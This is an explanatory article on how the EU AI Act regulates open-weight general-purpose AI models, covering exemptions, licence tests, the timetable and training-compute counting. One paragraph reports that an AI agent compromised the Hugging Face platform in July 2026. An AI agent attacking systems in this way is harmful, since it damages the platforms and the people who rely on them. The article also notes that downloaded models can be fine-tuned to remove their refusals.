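# How the EU AI Act monitors open-weight general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

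## Open weights and the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, says the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. An AI system is a finished product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is the large model underneath, such as the ones that power ChatGPT or Gemini, which many companies build into their own products. Chapter V of the Act covers these models. It places the heaviest duties on providers of the most capable ones, called models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). These providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model,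 reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Chapter V applies both to models that a company keeps on its own servers and to models that anyone can download. Downloadable models are harder to regulate because a regulator normally orders a company to repair or withdraw its product, and neither order has much effect on copies that thousands of people already have. A government that wants to act on a dangerous model therefore has to learn of it before its weights are released.

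### What publishing the weights changes

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights hold practically everything the model has learned. To run the model, a person needs only the weights, a description of the model's architecture and some standard software.

A company that keeps the weights private lets customers reach the model only through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Every request passes through computers that the company controls or rents, so it can log or refuse requests, close an abuser's account, patch the model or switch it off. A developer that publishes the weights has none of these controls over downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware without any record of the use going back to the developer. They can also train it further, including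 to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Deleting the original upload does not remove existing copies, and their holders can upload them elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Publishing a model's weights does not mean that everyone can use it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people would rent access from a hosting company, which could stop offering the model if a regulator asked. Fewer people could then use the model, but the released weights could not be recalled.

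The Act distinguishes "withdrawal" from "recall", although it defines these terms for AI systems and not for models. In the current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "withdrawal" means preventing further supply, while "recall" means getting a system back from its users or disabling it. The developer of an open-weight model can partly withdraw it by taking down its own upload, but cannot recall it.

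Recital 112 in the Act's preamble says that early information matters especially for planned open-source releases because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. The recital appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the chapter and its preamble. "More difficult" understates the problem for measures that depend on control of the copies, such as switching off a dangerous feature, but it is fair for paperwork, which a provider can complete at any time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes a similar concession in its recital on AI-made sexual images. That recital requires providers to correct misuse only so far as is reasonable given how they released the system, and it names open-source releases as an example.

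Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026 an AI agent running on two closed OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The developer of an open-weight model could answer those questions for its own servers, but not for copies running on other people's machines.

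### Can the law reach a model before release?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, but waiting until then is too late for a regulator. Article 52 addresses this problem for notification by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the condition for systemic risk. According to recital 112, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. This wording strongly suggests that the duty to notify starts before release.

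It is less clear when the other duties begin. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds the model's general abilities. A provider could cite Article 2(8) to dispute this broad reading, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

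### The terms the rules depend on

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use. A free and open-source licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A downloadable model whose licence bans commercial use is therefore open-weight, but its licence is not free and open-source.

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.5 by 1.2. *Training compute* is the total number of these steps used to train a model. A model with one billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, typically takes about 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by 23 zeros. The European Commission favors this measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, but it concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy for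 what a model can do.

Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition applies however the model reaches the market, including by open release. Since nobody can list every task a general model should be able to do, the Commission uses a rough test: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, plus the ability to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. A language model trained on broad internet text with 10^24 FLOP therefore very likely qualifies, while a model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech does not, because it performs one narrow task. A model below the compute threshold still counts if it turns out to be broadly capable.

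*Systemic risk* has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it. A clear example is a model that makes it much easier to develop a chemical weapon, and recital 110 mentions this kind of lowered barrier.

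On a plain reading, the word "specific" in that definition excludes harms that a far weaker model could cause just as well. Recital 110 is looser, since its list of risks also includes disinformation and discrimination, which hardly need a frontier model. More relevant to open weights are the factors the recital lists as influencing systemic risk, which include "release and distribution strategies" and the potential to remove guardrails. Lawmakers thus treated the way a developer releases a model as part of the risk.

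A *provider* is the person or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. If company A trains a model and uploads it to a repository that company B runs, A is the provider, not B. A company in California or Hangzhou that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris.

*Placing on the market* means making a model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The first upload of a model's weights to a public hub counts, even if they are free to download. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

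A developer abroad can also stay out of the EU market, but the Commission requires it to exclude distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission considers that company the provider. This rule shifts legal responsibility for open-weight models but does not keep the weights out of Europe.

### Who supervises, and what is binding

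The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office. Article 3(47) describes the Office as a function of the Commission, and any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. National authorities handle most other AI systems within their borders, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider of an open-weight model therefore deals mainly with one supervisor in Brussels rather than 27 national ones.

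Three texts matter to such a provider, and their legal force differs considerably. The Act is binding law and applies directly in every member state.

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky. The Act itself sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The 10^23 FLOP test for a general-purpose model is the Commission's own interpretation, which a provider could contest in court. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the test in the 2025 text.

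The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts delivered it to the Commission in July 2025, and it describes concrete ways to meet the Act's duties. Soares reported in July 2026 that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it, while X had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the best-known publishers of open weights because of its Llama models, did not sign but is still bound by the Act. Under Article 53(4), a provider that does not adhere to the Code or follow a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

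A provider gets a legal presumption that it complies only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. Signing the code of practice therefore gives a provider less legal certainty than following such a standard would. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

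### The timetable

The duties came into effect in stages. The dates for models come from the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers that place general-purpose models on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
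| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not give model providers a similar delay, and Mayer Brown, writing after the amendment, still lists August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Soon after the Commission gained enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

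Of the deadlines in the timetable, the August 2027 one suits open-weight models least. A company with an older closed model can add safeguards for every user by then. If a company published its model's weights in early 2025, it can still finish its documents and assess the risks, but copies of the weights will have been circulating for more than two years, and new safeguards won't reach them.

### The path of one open-weight model

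Suppose a company outside the EU plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then publish the weights.

1. Before the main training run starts, the company estimates the training compute and sees that it will pass 10^25 FLOP.
2. Within two weeks it notifies the Commission, giving the figure and the method behind it, through EU SEND, the secure upload platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* prescribe.
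3. It may argue in the same notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.
4. If the compute had stayed below the threshold, the Commission could still have designated the model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.
5. As the provider of a systemic-risk model, the company cannot use the open-source exemption, so it writes the full technical documentation and appoints a representative in the EU.
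6. It evaluates the model and reduces the risks it finds while it still has the only copy.
7. It uploads the weights to a public repository, which places the model on the EU market.
8. It goes on assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, now with little sight of who is running the model.
9. Another company that retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute becomes, in the Commission's view, the provider of the modified version and has to notify in its turn.
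10. If either company neglects its duties, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines.

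## Which open models are exempt, and when the exemption ends

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four basic duties, and providers based outside the EU have a fifth. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse the providers of some open models from three of the five:

- keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities
- informing developers who want to build the model into their own products
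- appointing an authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

The other two duties remain. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider of a systemic-risk model gets no exemption, whatever the model's licence.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to the article, so the Digital Omnibus did not change its exemption. The exemption matters mostly for models trained with between 10^23 FLOP, the test for a general-purpose model, and 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk.

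Finished AI systems have a separate open-source exemption in Article 2(12). The law firm Orrick's note *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exemption has little practical effect because it does not cover high-risk systems or those that interact directly with people. Orrick calls the exemption for models broader but still limited.

### What an exempt provider can leave out

The largest duty the exemption removes is preparing technical documentation for regulators. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption.

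This leaves a gap, because the computing resources also help determine whether the exemption applies. A provider that stays just below 10^25 FLOP does not have to keep an official file showing how it calculated that figure. The Commission can still ask for the calculation, since Article 53(3) requires all providers to cooperate with it, but it must first suspect a problem.

The exemption from providing information to other developers saves less work than it appears to. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it, which is much of what those developers need.

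The authorised representative matters more to the regulator. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. An exempt developer in California or Hangzhou doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the Office has to deal with the developer directly.

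### The licence test

Under Section 4 of the Commission's guidelines, a model is exempt only if it has a free and open-source licence, it is not monetised, and its weights are public with enough information to use them.

If a licence withholds the right to access, use, modify or redistribute the model, the European Commission does not regard it as free and open-source. The developer can require users to give credit, and can require them to pass on the model and its derivatives under the same or comparable terms. It cannot do any of the following:

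- limit use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbid people to redistribute the model or its components
- demand an extra licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users
- require separate commercial licences for particular uses

A developer can impose some restrictions without losing the exemption. It can check users' identity before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that excludes people in the EU would very likely break this condition. The developer can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on using the model to design pathogens would presumably meet these requirements, while a ban on use by the developer's competitors would not.

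This allowance for safety terms is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, under which a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on the same terms. It also departs from the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on any field of use. The Commission's choice is still sensible, because a developer should not lose the exemption for forbidding dangerous uses.

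### What counts as monetisation

Recital 103, in the Act's preamble, excludes from the exemption components that developers offer for a price or otherwise monetise, including through technical support. Article 53(2) does not contain this condition. Read literally, the recital would deny the exemption to a company that gave away its model and sold optional support.

The guidelines are more lenient, counting paid support as monetisation only if users have to buy it, or if the model would not work or be accessible without it. Optional services and premium versions with extra features do not count. A company can therefore publish its weights for free and also sell access to the same model on its own servers. It would lose the exemption if users could reach the model only through its own platform and had to pay or look at advertisements there.

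Dual licensing counts as monetisation. Typically, academics use the model for free while businesses pay, or anyone using it above a certain scale pays. Such a licence usually fails the licence test as well.

The Commission also treats the collection of personal data as a form of payment, unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A developer can therefore check identities by asking for a name and an email address to keep out known abusers, but it loses the exemption if it then adds the addresses to a marketing list. Recital 103 also accepts data use that improves compatibility or interoperability. Neither text applies the monetisation rule to transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

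### What the provider must publish

Besides the weights, the provider must publish the model's architecture and information on its usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system, such as instructions and tools. The Commission wants all this to be clear and specific enough for people to run and modify the model.

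The list does not include training data or training code, so a developer can qualify for the exemption without disclosing anything about its data beyond the compulsory summary.

### Three licences put to the test

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive. Section 2 of that licence grants everyone a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the work. Users must keep the notices and mark the files they change, and the guidelines allow both conditions. Mistral Large 3 therefore passes the licence test, but it would lose the exemption if it were a systemic-risk model.

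The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, in July 2026. Most of the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* follows the permissive MIT licence, but its second clause covers companies that sell access to language models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the Software" commercially. Under the guidelines, requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses disqualifies a model, so Kimi K3 does not qualify for the exemption, even though the clause affects only a small number of companies.

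The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had a better claim to the exemption. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that it added only a requirement that very large commercial products display the name "Kimi K2" on their interface. The guidelines permit attribution requirements, although requiring a name on the screen goes further than their example of a copyright notice.

Mistral has used a stricter cap than Moonshot's. Under Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a company with monthly revenue above $20 million is "not authorized to exercise any rights under this license". VentureBeat found the same sentence in the licence for Devstral 2, a Mistral coding model, and reported that the cap also covers fine-tuned versions.

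The technology site besthub.dev reports that MiniMax M2.7's licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes, such as personal research, and requires written permission for commercial use. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, had a similar licence, which "allows usage and modification for research and non-commercial usages", as Willison quotes in *Mistral Large 2*. Neither model qualifies for the exemption, because the guidelines explicitly exclude research-only and non-commercial licences.

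A provider can still legally release a model that fails the test. If the model does not have systemic risk, the provider has to write the documentation, inform downstream developers and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

Mistral published the weights of its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence. By the reasoning that applies to Kimi K3, this licence does not qualify for the exemption, although the one for Mistral Large 3 did. Mistral's documents do not state whether Mistral Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. If it is, it would not be exempt under any licence.

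### What changes for a systemic-risk model

The provider of a systemic-risk model loses all three exemptions and takes on the duties of Articles 52 and 55. The table combines the Commission's FAQ with the text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Duty | Exempt open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
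| Information for downstream developers, Art. 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU, Art. 54 | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes |
| Notification when the model meets the compute threshold, Art. 52 | No | Yes |
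| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Art. 55(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, Art. 55(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents, Art. 55(1)(c) | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, Art. 55(1)(d) | No | Yes |

A model loses the exemption as soon as it crosses the compute threshold. The extra duties apply from that point, even while the provider contests the classification. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision.

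Designation after release causes a different problem. Suppose a small company releases a model under Apache 2.0 without technical documentation or a representative, as the exemption allows, and the Commission designates the model a year later. The company then has to document a training run from the year before. It also needs a representative, whom providers must appoint under Article 54 before the model reaches the market, and the article has no grace period for this situation. A developer working close to the frontier would be wise to keep the documentation from the start, even while exempt.

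### Why lawmakers drew the line there

Recitals 102 to 104 give the official reasons for the exemption. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, a law firm's copy of the text, presents open models as contributing to research, innovation and economic growth. It also states that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and the usage information is already highly transparent. The exemption waives documents that serve the same purpose, so requiring them would add little.

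The European Commission's *Recital 104* limits this argument in two ways. An open licence does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it respected copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary stay compulsory. For example, the European Open Source AI Index records no information on Mistral Large 3's pretraining data, despite the model's permissive licence. Mistral may still have published the training summary, which is a separate document. For systemic-risk models, the recital adds that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt the provider.

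The reasoning is convincing for downstream developers, who can download an open model and test it themselves. It is weaker for regulators, who cannot tell from the weights which safety tests the developer ran or how the model did on them. The recital is right about systemic-risk models, because publishing the weights lets outsiders use a dangerous capability as well as study it.

The line between exempt and non-exempt open models emerged from the negotiations of 2023. According to europeansources.info, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December. Parliament's text exempted free and open-source AI components but expressly excluded "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on, from the exemption. Under that text, an open foundation model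 would have had broadly the same duties as a closed one.

Open-source developers objected to this. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, welcomed the friendly language in Parliament's recitals but warned that the Act as drafted might still stifle open models. In a joint paper published by EleutherAI, commercial and nonprofit groups complained of "impractical barriers" for contributors. They asked lawmakers to define AI components clearly and to confirm that developing them together and sharing them in public repositories would not subject developers to the Act's requirements.

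In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. The December deal was a compromise that created two tiers. It placed light duties on all general-purpose models, with an exemption for open ones, and heavy duties on the most capable models, open or not. The negotiators met in private, so we can compare the drafts to see what changed, but not who conceded what.

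Open-source groups got part of what they wanted on repositories. Under Recital 103, putting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation. But uploading a model still places it on the market and can trigger duties.

### Open-washing and the burden on developers

Critics of the exemption worry about "open-washing", or advertising a model as open while restricting what people can do with it. The French open-source consultancy inno3 argues that the Act's definition makes this possible, citing Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples. The Mistral example is doubtful, because Mistral released that model under Apache 2.0. Llama is a better example, since Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. But in its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act as denying the exemption to models with restrictive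 licences, including those with this kind of user cap, however developers advertise them.

Enforcement is weaker because Article 53 sets up no procedure for claiming the exemption. Each provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, and the Commission learns of a mistake only if it looks. However, a company gains only modestly from a false claim. It avoids preparing two sets of documents and perhaps appointing a representative, but it must still meet its copyright duties and any duties attached to systemic risk. Developers outside Europe who would rather not have a representative there are probably the most tempted to make a false claim.

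inno3's other objection is harder to answer. The Act demands neither access to the training data nor any practical means of reproducing the model. A developer can therefore meet every condition while outsiders remain unable to rebuild the model or check its data in detail. The training summary only partly fills this gap.

Some open-source developers complain that the exemption relieves them of too little, because a copyright policy and a training summary still take real work for a volunteer project. Some projects, however, are exempt from these duties too. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, distinguishes full from partial exemptions and lists models developed for research among those that may qualify. The Commission also does not consider most people who fine-tune someone else's model to be providers.

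The complaint about burden is less persuasive for the largest models. A developer that can pay to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can normally afford lawyers and safety testers too. Mistral, for example, raised €3 billion in September 2026. The complaint is strongest for a small developer whose model the Commission designates even though it falls below that threshold. That developer would have the same duties as Google or OpenAI, with far fewer staff.

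## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines leave the tests for those capabilities to later legislation. For now, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't have to prove that it does, and a provider that disagrees has to supply the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives this figure and marks no amendment.

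A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days. An older Q&A from the European Commission puts the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

Providers do the counting themselves. The annex to the guidelines describes two methods, and a provider may use another if it is accurate enough.

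### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method works out how many operations the chips performed:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units).
- L is the time they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak speed that the chips actually reach.

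Utilisation is well below 100% in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 70 days, which is about 6.05 million seconds. The European Commission's H100 example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%. With those values, C = 10,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would pass the threshold about a third of the way through the run.

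If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If it uses several kinds of chip at once, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each.

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak speed compared with 16-bit ones. A provider that trained in 8-bit but calculated its compute from the 16-bit peak speed, without adjusting the utilisation, would report about half the true figure.

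### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method starts from the model and its data. For large dense language models, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the total number of parameters, which here means the weights. D is the number of training tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. If the model goes through the same data several times, each pass counts. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

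The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

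6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the figures Meta reported for the model of about 30.8 million H100 hours and around 40% utilisation. The two results differ by about 16%.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the Commission's annex, one small model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while another with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

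The approximation omits the operations that compare tokens with each other, which grow with the length of the text the model reads at once. The guidelines allow this omission when a model's parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. As written, practically every language model meets that condition. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the guidelines cite, applies the one-twelfth rule to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), not its parameter count. Widths are in the thousands, so the real condition can fail when a developer trains on very long documents. A provider that does a lot of such training should count the extra operations separately.

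### Why only active parameters count

Most of the largest open-weight models of the past two years have a mixture-of-experts architecture rather than a dense one. Large parts of these networks consist of many parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. A model's *active* parameters are those used to process a given token.

When a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use an expert for a token, that expert performs no operations in the forward or backward pass. The number of operations therefore depends on the active parameters, although the computer has to store all the parameters.

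The guidelines have no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models. They give the formula 6 · P · D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, only for some dense models. For other neural networks, they give a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes during training by the number of operations in each full pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, this comes to roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

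The choice can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold, but most of those operations were not performed during training.

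### What goes into the total

The accuracy of both methods depends on which activities a provider counts. Under the guidelines, only operations that directly update the weights count towards the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose. More activities count towards the 10^25 threshold, so the same model can have two different compute figures. Recital 111 includes all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission bases a general rule on this: providers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

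Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generated. If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the forward passes that produced the data, including any data it discarded. For example, if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the forward passes for all 100.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data later discarded, can put a model over the notification threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To obtain some of those tokens, it had a dense model with 400 billion parameters generate 10 trillion tokens, and it kept half of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the company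 has to notify the Commission. If it counted only the compute for the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have to notify.

The same reasoning presumably applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but they are private data generated by forward passes, and they contribute to the model's capabilities. Outsiders' estimates of training compute usually cover only pre-training, so they are probably too low for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

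Existing weights count as well. If a provider averages or merges the weights of several models, or starts training from weights that already exist, it adds the compute behind them. A company that builds on its own earlier model therefore cannot start again from zero. (A different test applies to a downstream modifier, who changes another company's model.)

Providers can leave out the following:

- the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one
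- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), since these only measure the model
- failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and research that helps only by teaching the staff something
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
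- repeated calculations that serve only to save memory

The last item matters mainly for the hardware method. Developers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. This repeated work adds to chip activity, so a provider that measures raw chip activity may subtract it.

Public synthetic data is excluded on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other public data. As written, the exclusion also seems to help a company that publishes its own synthetic data. In the example above, if the company released all 10 trillion generated tokens, it could leave out 8 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall well below the threshold.

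Distillation is the exclusion that matters most for open-weight models. A company can train a very large model, keep it private, and use it to train a smaller one that it releases. The larger model's training does not count towards the smaller one's total, although the smaller model gains some of its abilities. The exclusion covers only that training, so under the general rule the provider should still count the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model.

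### The margin of error

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute for a run that has not finished or even begun. The provider should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

The 30% margin does not change the result for Llama 3.1 405B, because 30% less than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is still far above the 10^25 threshold. It does matter for models near the threshold. If a provider estimates 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

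The guidelines tie the duty to notify to the estimated value, not to the top of its range. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 can therefore wait to notify, although it has to keep monitoring its compute. A cautious provider might notify anyway, because the threshold in Article 51(2) applies to the compute actually used, and the Act contains no 30% allowance. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the threshold as "≥10²⁵" where the Act has "greater than", but this difference hardly matters by comparison.

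### Where large open-weight models stand

Outsiders can estimate training compute more easily for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can see how many parameters a model has and how many are active, so they need only the number of training tokens to estimate pre-training compute. Developers of closed models usually keep all these numbers secret.

The table applies the formula to several large open-weight models, with two from 2024 for comparison. The estimates cover pre-training only. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

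| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
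| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | — | — | 41 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | — | 49 billion | — | — | 34 trillion |

Only the oldest model in the table is clearly above the threshold. The mixture-of-experts models that followed it needed much less compute per token, even though some have far more parameters.

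Mistral Large 4 could fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With 49 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion training tokens. That is a large but plausible amount, since two of the small models in the Commission's annex were trained on 36 trillion tokens each. Training Mistral Large 4 on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while 20 trillion would take about 5.9 × 10^24. Any reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would add to these totals.

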